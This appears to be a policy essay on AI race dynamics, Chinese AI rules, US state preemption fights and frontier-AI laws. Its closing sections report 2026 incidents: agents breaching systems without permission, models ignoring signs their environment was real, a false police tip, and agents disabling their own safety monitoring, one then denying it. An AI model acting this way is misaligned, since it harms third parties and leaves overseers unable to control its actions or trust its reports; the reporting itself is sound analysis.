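Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the rival can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4. Winning that way is worth about 0.4 to the rival, while losing is worth half of 0.6, or 0.3. So the rival cuts, the leader has to respond, and this continues until the leader's safety is down to 0.4. The rival would then have to go below 0.2 to win, which would be worth less than the 0.2 (half of 0.4) it gets from losing, so it stops cutting. The leader wins with its safety at 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster.

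In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A bigger lead makes the race safer because the leader can take more precautions. The narrowing gap, which Abiri cites as a reason not to race, would therefore make a race more dangerous. More enmity has the same effect. If the teams in the example thought a rival's success was as bad as a disaster, the leader's safety level would fall to 0.2. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers the extreme case, in which governments think coming second would be infinitely bad and so race no matter how large the possible catastrophe is. Politicians who describe losing to China as the end of freedom may be making such a catastrophe more likely.

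The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to show the average chance of disaster when capability can be anything from 0 to 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the risk in every column. When teams know nothing, a team with four rivals expects to lose, so it gives up less by making its own AI more dangerous. When they know everything, a larger field makes it more likely that another team is close behind the leader. But extra teams can slightly lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. With capability ranging up to 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7%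 to 4.0%, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is less likely to win a larger race.

Knowing how close the teams are tends to make a race more dangerous, because teams that discover they are close compete harder. But *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead is very likely to decide the race. Otherwise public knowledge makes the race safer on balance, because some teams learn that they are far apart and compete less.

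The model is much simpler than a real race. In it, every team chooses its safety level once, all teams feel the same enmity, and there is a single prize. Precautions always slow a team down, and only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster. A disaster hurts every team equally and leaves nothing of value. There are no regulators, treaties or inspectors. The percentages are therefore not forecasts, although the reasons behind them could well apply to real companies.

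Some later models let the teams cooperate. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, study a promise that the winner will give away part of an enormous profit. If the winner in the two-team example had to give half its prize to causes that both teams valued as highly as their own success, losing would matter less to each team, and the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 20%. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time. For some levels of danger, both firms racing and both going slowly are stable outcomes, so each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Congress in 2023 that an American pause would hand power to adversaries, but in September 2026 he called for "pacing the frontier". The two positions are compatible if he now thinks others would slow down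 too.

The 2013 model also suggests an argument for national regulation that doesn't depend on China. In March 2026, according to Stanford HAI, Anthropic's Arena score was 1,503, only 8 points above xAI's, and Google and OpenAI were close behind. Because all four companies are American, a federal rule could make them take the same precautions without changing their order. The leader would then have to worry mainly about China's ByteDance, which was 39 points behind. Washington could keep tightening the rule until a Chinese company was likely to overtake the leader.

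Some competitors are outside the United States and China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries trying to build artificial general intelligence, AI that roughly matches human abilities. Several dismissed safety concerns. Most were presumably too far behind to matter, but if methods keep getting cheaper, a careless latecomer could become a serious competitor.

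### Does China regulate AI?

When Trump cancelled Biden's order on AI, Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the order had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same", to which he answered "Obviously not".

China had binding rules on AI before the United States had a federal law. Abiri lists several. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. Later that year, rules on "deep synthesis" required labels on some AI-generated content, and China has since extended labelling more widely. The generative AI measures of July 2023 require providers to undergo security assessments, file details of their algorithms with the government and respect "core socialist values". Baidu, a search company, had to hold back its chatbot for about six months during the assessment.

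Abiri cites that delay to show that China's rules are a burden, and quick approvals to show that oversight needn't slow anyone down. Both may be true, since regulators are often slowest with the first product of a new kind. Eleven companies had approval within a month of the measures taking effect, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. Beijing had also dropped a licence requirement from its draft. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang thinks this leniency may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage, so fear of losing the race seems to weaken rules in both countries.

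A supporter of the race argument could fairly answer that these are the wrong kind of rules. They mostly govern what a chatbot may tell the public, and because they cover only services offered to the public, a company can train a dangerous model and use it internally without breaking them. Sacks would have been closer to the truth if he had said that China does little to regulate the dangers American safety researchers fear most.

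That may be changing. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). The same month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The plan is not yet law, and Beijing could soften the new rules as it softened those of 2023, but it is no longer safe to assume that China will leave the most capable models alone.

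China's proposed export controls would restrict Chinese companies but do little to slow development inside China. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes a draft list of 23 technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use one through a website. Technology that is already public would be exempt. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse.

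### What the dialogue changes

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

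An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. Regular talks might also reduce enmity, and less enmity lowers the risk in every version of the 2013 model. The talks weaken the claim that Beijing would never discuss limits, and they give officials a place to negotiate them.

But talking does not oblige either country to test a model, delay a release or admit an inspector. An agreement to slow down would need a way to check compliance, which is difficult when developers train models in private data centres and can copy them in minutes. Until the two governments agree on limits that each can verify, an American who distrusts Beijing has nearly as much reason as before to worry about the United States slowing down alone.

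## Should Washington stop American states from regulating AI?

Many of the rules that OpenAI and Google complained about when they invoked the race with China came from American states. Legislators in all 50 states introduced AI bills in 2025, and 38 states adopted some, according to Ropes & Gray. Since then President Trump and Republican leaders in Congress have repeatedly tried to override such laws. Congress has not passed any such override, so the administration has turned to lawsuits, grant conditions and federal agencies.

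### Minimum, maximum or moratorium

The power a "national standard" leaves to the states depends on whether it sets a minimum or a maximum, which American politicians usually call a floor and a ceiling. Suppose a state requires AI developers to report serious accidents within 24 hours, and Congress then passes a law that allows 72. If the federal law is a floor, developers still have 24 hours in that state and 72 elsewhere. If it is a ceiling, they have 72 hours everywhere. A moratorium alone would suspend the state's deadline without creating a federal one, so nobody would have to report anything.

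The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, offers the Clean Air Act as a model of a federal minimum. The Act works that way for factories and power stations, for which states may set stricter limits. But for new cars, only California may seek permission to write its own standards, which other states can then copy. Congress could divide AI regulation in a similar way, with one national rule for training models and a minimum standard for using them in hiring or medicine.

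A federal maximum isn't always a loss for safety, because a strict one would protect people in states that have no AI law. But a very weak maximum differs little from a moratorium on state laws. AI Now Institute's *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards* warns against federal rules that would block stronger state laws while requiring little themselves.

### Two failures in Congress

In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's main tax and spending bill. The bill was going through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority. Most other bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. To fit the procedure, the Senate's version made the moratorium a condition for receiving federal broadband money. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

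The idea was more popular than that margin suggests. Ted Cruz, its leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove the measure after a compromise with a Republican opponent collapsed. Still, Republicans were divided. Whittaker's *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead* calls preemption the party's biggest internal disagreement on technology, because Republican states were writing their own rules and their governors were defending them against the White House.

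Supporters tried again later that year with the defence authorisation bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress passes it every year. Congress left preemption out of that bill too. Ropes & Gray think courts could treat the two refusals as a sign that Congress does not intend to keep the states out of AI.

### What an executive order can do

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 to counter what it calls "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". The order required the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The commerce secretary had to list the "onerous" laws and specify when states that have them could lose money from a federal broadband programme. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their own grants.

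None of this voids a state law. State law gives way to the Constitution, to federal statutes and to regulations that Congress has authorised an agency to make, and a president's instructions to his own officials are none of these. Even a conflict with federal law has no effect until somebody raises it in court. The law firm Ropes & Gray told clients that companies must keep obeying a state's AI law until a court strikes it down.

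Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports the view of EPIC, which has contested every federal preemption move since the order. EPIC is right that a president cannot erase state AI laws. Its claim about agencies is too broad as a general rule, because Congress can give an agency the power to override state law, but it may well be right about AI.

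The order asked two agencies to try to block state AI laws. It told the Federal Communications Commission, which can override some state barriers to telecommunications services, to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, though it is unclear how a chatbot would count as a telecommunications service. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices. The argument is that a state law requiring a company to alter a model's "truthful outputs" forces the company to deceive its customers, and so conflicts with that ban.

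States have good replies to this. They have long enforced their own consumer laws alongside the FTC's, and nobody traditionally thought that the federal ban displaced those laws. They could also argue that a step this large needs clear permission from Congress. And it is hard to say what a truthful output is when a program ranks job applicants, since a ranking is partly a judgement about what an employer ought to value.

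The threat to withhold grants is legally doubtful as well. The Supreme Court lets Congress attach conditions to federal money if the conditions are clear and related to the money's purpose. A law on hiring software has little to do with laying broadband cable, and here the executive, not Congress, is choosing the condition. But a state that needs the money now may comply rather than spend years challenging the condition in court.

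The Justice Department can support a company that sues a state, or sue the state directly. If it sues directly, it must show that the state law injures a federal interest. Courts are usually lenient about this requirement, but Ropes & Gray expect judges to apply it more strictly here because, by the order's own account, there is no national AI standard for a state to violate.

### The Commerce Clause argument

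The Constitution's Commerce Clause gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts have read into it an implied limit on the states, called the dormant Commerce Clause because it applies even when Congress has passed no law. A state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or place an undue burden on interstate trade.

The argument applies better to AI than to most products because a developer typically trains one model for the whole country. If California regulates how that model is trained, training a second one for Texas would be expensive, so California's legislators partly decide what Texans can buy. The order therefore accuses some states of regulating "beyond State borders".

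The Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* made this argument much harder to win. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, and producers complained that they would have to rebuild farms across the country. The Court refused to strike down the law merely because of its effects in other states.

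Courts have also rejected challenges to state laws on what internet services may show, reasoning that a company that changes its content in one state can still do as it likes in the others. Ropes & Gray think this reasoning may fit AI even better, because a developer can vary a model's behaviour by location. The argument seems right for a rule about what a chatbot tells users in Denver. It is less convincing for a rule about training, though the pork producers had a similar problem and still lost their case.

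The easiest way to win such a case is to show that a state law favours the state's own businesses, but most state AI laws do not. A challenger could instead argue that a law's burden on trade clearly outweighs its local benefits. The Supreme Court kept that test in 2023, though the justices disagreed about how to apply it. The test requires evidence of both the burden and the benefits, and hardly anyone has such evidence for laws this new.

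The first federal interventions have relied mostly on other arguments. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Justice Department backed xAI's free-speech challenge to a Minnesota ban on "nudification", the use of AI to add realistic nudity to pictures of people. The penalty is $500,000 per violation, but xAI waited nearly three months after the law was signed before suing. In September the judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because of that delay, and did not discuss whether the free-speech claim was likely to succeed. xAI appealed the same day, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

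### Colorado's law

Colorado's Governor Polis signed the state's AI act in 2024 with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to the National Law Review. The act's duty of care would have covered decisions such as hiring, lending and insurance. The legislature later postponed the act's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

xAI sued on 9 April. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims, including one under the Commerce Clause. The company objected particularly to an exemption for discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", which it saw as the state's politics written into its model. When the Justice Department joined the case, it was the first time it had intervened against a state AI law, Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado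 AI law* (2026) reported.

The federal government based its complaint mainly on equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified discrimination by government. It argued that a company afraid of liability would adjust its system until the disparities between groups disappeared, which would force it to take race and sex into account. This is a serious objection to any rule that judges companies by their results, but Colorado's act required reasonable care, which a company could perhaps have shown by testing its system and removing bad data, without aiming at equal results.

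No court decided which reading was right, because the legislature replaced the act first. Sponsors introduced the new bill on 1 May, and both chambers had passed it by 12 May. The lawsuit probably hurried legislators, but federal pressure can't be the whole explanation, because Polis had wanted changes for two years.

The replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives people information and a chance to object. Suppose an employer in Denver rejects a job applicant partly because software gave them a low score. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the employer must have posted a notice that it uses such software, and within 30 days it must explain in plain language what part the software played. The applicant can find out which product it was and where its data came from. They can correct a factual error, such as a job missing from their record, but can't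 demand a correction of the score itself. They can also ask for a trained person to review the decision, with the power to overrule it, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

If the employer ignores all this, the applicant can't sue under the act. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 he must first give the employer 60 days to fix any fixable violation. Discrimination remains illegal under older laws, so the main thing lost from the 2024 act is the duty to look for discrimination before somebody complains.

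Business and consumer groups still disagree about the details. The attorney general's office published interim draft rules in October 2026 and said it would focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The US Chamber of Commerce replied that this promise is not binding and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. Crenshaw (2026) also complains in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the state has not estimated what compliance will cost. EPIC and two other groups asked for stronger rules.

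The start date may matter less than either side suggests. The court order that froze enforcement of the 2024 act also covers any replacement passed in the same legislative session, so it appears to cover the new act. xAI has 28 days after the attorney general adopts the final rules to file its request for an injunction. If he adopts them on 1 January, his deadline, xAI can wait until 29 January, and he could never act on violations that occur before the judge rules on the request.

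EPIC is therefore right about the erasing of state laws, but it leaves out that the 2024 act never applied to anyone, though no court found anything wrong with it. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that in July 2026, two months after the act's repeal, the administration issued a proposal that still singled it out.

### Is the patchwork real?

The number of state laws is a poor measure of the burden on companies. A rule on AI in health insurance and another on disclosure by chatbots don't conflict, and few companies have to follow both. A better test is whether two states regulate the same thing differently, as California and Colorado do. California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's.

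| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Businesses with revenue above about $28 million, or that handle or sell a lot of personal data | Organisations of any size, including non-profits |
| A score that a person considers before deciding | Exempt if that person understands it, weighs other information and can overrule it | Covered if it has more than a trivial effect on the outcome |
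| Notice before use | Detailed, including any right to opt out | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Remedy | An opt-out or a human appeal, with exceptions | Correction of false data, and human review where commercially reasonable |
| Insurance and public benefits | Not covered | Covered |

A national employer can't satisfy both Colorado's and California's laws by following the stricter one, because each is stricter in some respects. Colorado's law covers a small charity that scores applicants, but California's doesn't. A large company whose software rejects people without human involvement may have to offer Californians an opt-out that Coloradans don't get.

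Some of the compliance work overlaps between states, though. Suppose one state's law costs a company 10, of which 8 goes on things every state wants, such as listing its software and keeping records, and 2 on local details. If ten states pass such laws, the company pays 8 once and 2 ten times, or 28 in total. One equally demanding federal law would cost 10 and save 18. Repealing everything would save 28, but 10 of that would come from dropping the protection. Proponents of a bare moratorium often count the whole 28 as the cost of the patchwork, though uniform rules would save only 18.

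A second complaint is that one large state ends up setting the rules for the whole country. JD Supra says that SB 53, California's law on frontier models, is widely viewed as a de facto standard-setter. A developer with one flagship model is unlikely to write one safety plan for California and another for Ohio. Ohio's voters have a fair grievance, but preemption without a federal rule would leave the choice to the developer and give those voters no more say over AI.

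The case for federal expertise is strongest for the most capable models. Washington has the classified intelligence that Thierer mentioned, and few states could recruit a team able to test whether a frontier model could help someone make biological weapons. The case is much weaker for decisions about jobs, housing or insurance, where state officials have decades of experience.

The states' defenders usually call them laboratories, where one state can try a rule before the rest of the country adopts it. Colorado partly supports this view, because it corrected its own law faster than Congress probably would have. But the original law never applied, so it produced no evidence on whether a duty of care reduces discrimination, and some companies had already prepared for it. States can learn something useful from each other only if some of their laws stay in force long enough for somebody to measure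 the results.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that state lawmakers have protected families while Congress stalled. Online privacy supports his argument. Congress spent years divided over whether a federal privacy law should allow stricter state laws, and Biometric Update notes that the AI debate now repeats this unresolved dispute. States passed their own privacy laws in the meantime. If Congress had first frozen those laws and then failed to agree, Americans would have had neither the state laws nor a federal one.

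### The framework and the Great American AI Act

The December order also told two of Trump's advisers to draft a law that would override most state AI laws but spare those on child safety, data centre infrastructure and states' own purchases. On 20 March 2026 the White House published its legislative framework, which would also shield developers from some state penalties. The framework would remove many state rules and create no agency to replace them, which is fairly close to what the AI Now Institute had warned about.

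On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a more balanced proposal. Their 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, had three sponsors from each party. It would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but states could still regulate how people use the models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would instead require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks. The draft defines these as foreseeable and material risks of death or injury to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The draft would also require audits every six months, according to Tech Times' *Federal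 AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

For the largest developers, the draft would set a federal maximum that includes a substantial rule. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal version. Congress would be adopting what several states have tried, which is close to how the laboratory argument is supposed to work.

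For other developers, the draft looks more like a moratorium. It would suspend a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. A company with revenue of $100 million would no longer have to publish them, and the federal requirement for large developers would not apply to it. The draft also depends on a distinction between development and use that is unclear. If a state barred chatbots from encouraging suicide, a developer might have to retrain its model to comply, and could then argue that the state was regulating development.

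Carson called the preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the present floor into a ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk, but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". That is a sensible test, which the draft arguably passes for the biggest companies and fails for the rest. The time limit answers part of the criticism, since Congress would have to act again to keep the states out after three years. But AI changes a lot in three years, and a state that discovered a new danger in how companies train models would have to wait or persuade Congress to act. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release, Tech Times reported.

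### After the November elections

Even before Republicans lost Congress, a new moratorium passed as an ordinary bill would have needed the votes of seven Democratic senators, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*. From January 2027 Democrats will control both chambers and decide which bills reach a vote, so a moratorium on its own will then have almost no chance of passing.

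Trump could veto a federal minimum, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the elections but thinks the elections could still lead to a federal standard. Obernolte and Trahan tried the obvious bargain, in which companies accept binding duties in return for temporary relief from state rules, but Democrats now have less reason to take it. Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would leave stronger state laws in force, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

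The administration can keep suing states and threatening their grants without Congress, but it has not yet won a ruling on the merits in either the Colorado or the Minnesota case. The Minnesota appeal is mostly about whether xAI waited too long. So if xAI keeps its Commerce Clause claim when it challenges Colorado's new act, the Colorado judge may be the first to decide whether the Constitution limits state AI laws as the order claims.

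## What binds the developers of the most capable AI today, and what does not?

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will follow on 1 January 2027. Courts and Congress are arguing over whether states may regulate AI. The United States has no comparable federal law. In the European Union, the AI Act has set duties since August 2025 for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks.

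CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from a Washington think tank, finds that these laws all require a developer to write a safety plan, look for dangerous abilities in its models, reduce the risks it finds and disclose some of this to the public. The laws differ more in which developers and dangers they cover.

### Three laws, duty by duty

SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure and is a milder successor to SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*, SB 1047 would have required shutdown mechanisms and extensive testing before launch, and would have made developers strictly liable.

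New York also scaled back its law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Legislators then rewrote it to resemble California's law, and she signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The table compares the heaviest duties under each law.

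| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Training computation | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | From 10²⁵ operations, or by official designation |
| Developer's annual revenue | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | No minimum |
| Dangers covered | Mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes, loss of control | The same | The same, plus large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights |
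| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Testing by outsiders | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used any | The same | Expected, with exceptions |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes, mostly through a separate directive |
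| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The computation threshold counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model. By May 2026 the research group Epoch AI had identified only three models above 10²⁶ operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about 15 more above the European threshold. CSIS infers that SB 53 would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. That is probably too few, because the duty depends on how much computation developers actually used, which they seldom publish. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell which companies the law covers.

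A fixed threshold can also miss cheap models like DeepSeek's. Probably for that reason, New York's legislators extended their bill to distilled models, which learn from a larger model's outputs. They later removed that provision, perhaps because developers could reach the same result another way. The European AI Office can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. This design seems better, although it gives officials more discretion.

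The state laws let each company write its own safety plan and then punish it for breaking that plan. New York requires large developers to publish their plans and "adhere to" them, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A state can therefore enforce promises that a company could previously ignore. But SB 53 also lets a developer change its plan if it publishes the new version with its reasons, so a company can usually remove a promise before breaking it.

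European developers also write their own plans, but the AI Office can examine them. The Act describes the duties broadly and leaves the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice. The reporting deadlines and outside testing in the table come from this code. A developer that does not sign the code must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $300 million in Europe. In California it is $1 million per violation, which the developer earns in less than an hour. Bad publicity or a later lawsuit might well worry the developer more than that fine.

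In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the "digital omnibus". The delays it proposed mainly concerned the AI Act's separate rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring software, and it left the start date of the duties on general-purpose models unchanged. Models already on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with those duties, but that grace period was in the original Act.

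Illinois has since become the third state with such a law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. The Illinois law, SB 315, goes further than California's and New York's by requiring outside evaluations. Both of those states considered this requirement but dropped it, in New York after fierce opposition.

### What Washington asks for

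These laws keep the threshold of 10²⁶ operations that Biden's cancelled 2023 order used for its reporting duty. Trump at first did not replace the order with anything similar at the federal level.

The Trump administration became more interested in safety in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the White House was considering an order that would allow such models to be released only after they had been "proven safe". Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI already had such agreements.

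The order Trump signed on 2 June was milder than Hassett had suggested, because it ruled out compulsory licences. The period of access requested before release was cut from 90 days in earlier drafts to 30 in the final version, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The government is to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which models the review covers, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

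Ten days later the government used export controls to block people who were not American citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. So Washington has some power to restrict a model, but export law governs who may get a technology and doesn't provide a general test of whether it is safe.

The White House accord of 29 September is even less binding than the June order's review framework, though it covers more of what happens inside a company. Basu reported that its controls include outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and that it refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December the administration's AI task force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The companies also agreed to form internal safety teams by then, according to a Reuters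 story carried by The Jerusalem Post. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so an auditor who starts on 31 December may have no minimum standard to audit against for the first month.

No law directly penalises a company for missing either date. A company that falsely claimed to have met one could face a lawsuit for deception, like those several states have brought against OpenAI.

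### The case for promises

Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that Vice President Vance defended the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The most obvious advantage of this approach is speed. Six companies signed the accord in a day. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported the same month that none of the 11 bills had reached a vote of the full House.

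Companies can also act before officials know there is a problem. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it resumed with no live internet access during frontier training. A regulator might have taken longer than eleven days to learn what had happened.

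Expertise is another advantage. The safety plans that SB 53 and the RAISE Act require began largely as industry practice, and legislators copied them. A company can also revise a promise when a new danger appears, while a legislature may take years to amend a statute. AEI agrees that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. But it concludes that the law should require companies to be transparent and to keep their safety commitments, so even a free-market argument for flexibility can support a binding rule.

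AI companies have a mixed record of keeping past promises. In May 2024 leading developers made the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included publishing safety plans. CSIS later counted 20 signatories. It cites a tracker that gave Anthropic a B– for keeping these commitments and the other leading developers a C or worse. It also cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation and its grades involve judgement, but it is easier to check whether a company has reported such tests.

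Some companies have also withdrawn promises. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models. The Next Web reported that more than a thousand people signed a statement in November calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and that the statement's organisers cited this decision. The models of AI races help explain the decision. A pause puts a company at a greater disadvantage when its rivals are close behind and have not promised to stop, so the promise is hardest to keep when the race is most dangerous. A law that applied to every developer would remove much of that difficulty, at least among American companies.

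Expertise is of little use if managers ignore it. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents, which are models that act on a computer by themselves, repeatedly entered systems without permission. In June an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Fortune reported that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June.

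Anthropic disclosed four cases between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had ignored evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta confirmed a similar incident in August, and Google did so in September. On 9 October, Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In one case in July, a model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site, and the police complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it.

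Probably no law required the companies to report most of this. Only one of the state laws, SB 53, was in force at the time. It requires a report if a loss of control causes death or injury, if a catastrophic risk causes harm, or if somebody is hurt after an unauthorised person gets hold of a model's weights. On the published facts, neither the Medicare breach nor the false tip seems to meet any of these conditions.

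SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI described something close to this on 20 October, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. Lawyers could still dispute whether the incident showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

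The European code more plausibly covers the break-ins, because it requires a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. But it is debatable whether the AI Act applies to an unreleased model that a company is testing in America, and before August the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking the rules on models. The usual data-breach laws would not have helped much either, because they mostly require the organisation that held the data to report a breach, and it may not know an agent was there.

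So the companies probably published much of this without having to, which counts in favour of relying on them. But they also chose when to publish. Australia waited until September for a report of the Medicare breach. If OpenAI had discovered the breach on 30 June, a 72-hour rule would have required a report by 3 July and a 15-day rule by 15 July.

Those deadlines run from the day a company discovers or identifies an incident, so a company that monitors its agents badly can comply with the law and still report very late. The Philadelphia delay was partly a delay in noticing the incident. Under SB 53, reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the developer does not have to tell the owner of the system that its agent entered. A better rule for this kind of incident would cover unauthorised access even when nobody is hurt and require the developer to warn the victim.

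### Where the law stops

The incidents often involved tests or internal work, which the law covers least well. The June order's review takes place before a release, so it does not cover models that a company keeps to itself. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state, normally every three months, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but officials do not test the models. In a September coalition letter, ARI (2026) told the Senate that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models.

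A strict rule that applied only at release could make this gap worse. A company that could not get a model approved would have a reason to keep using it internally, perhaps to write software or help develop the next model, while the public learned little about it.

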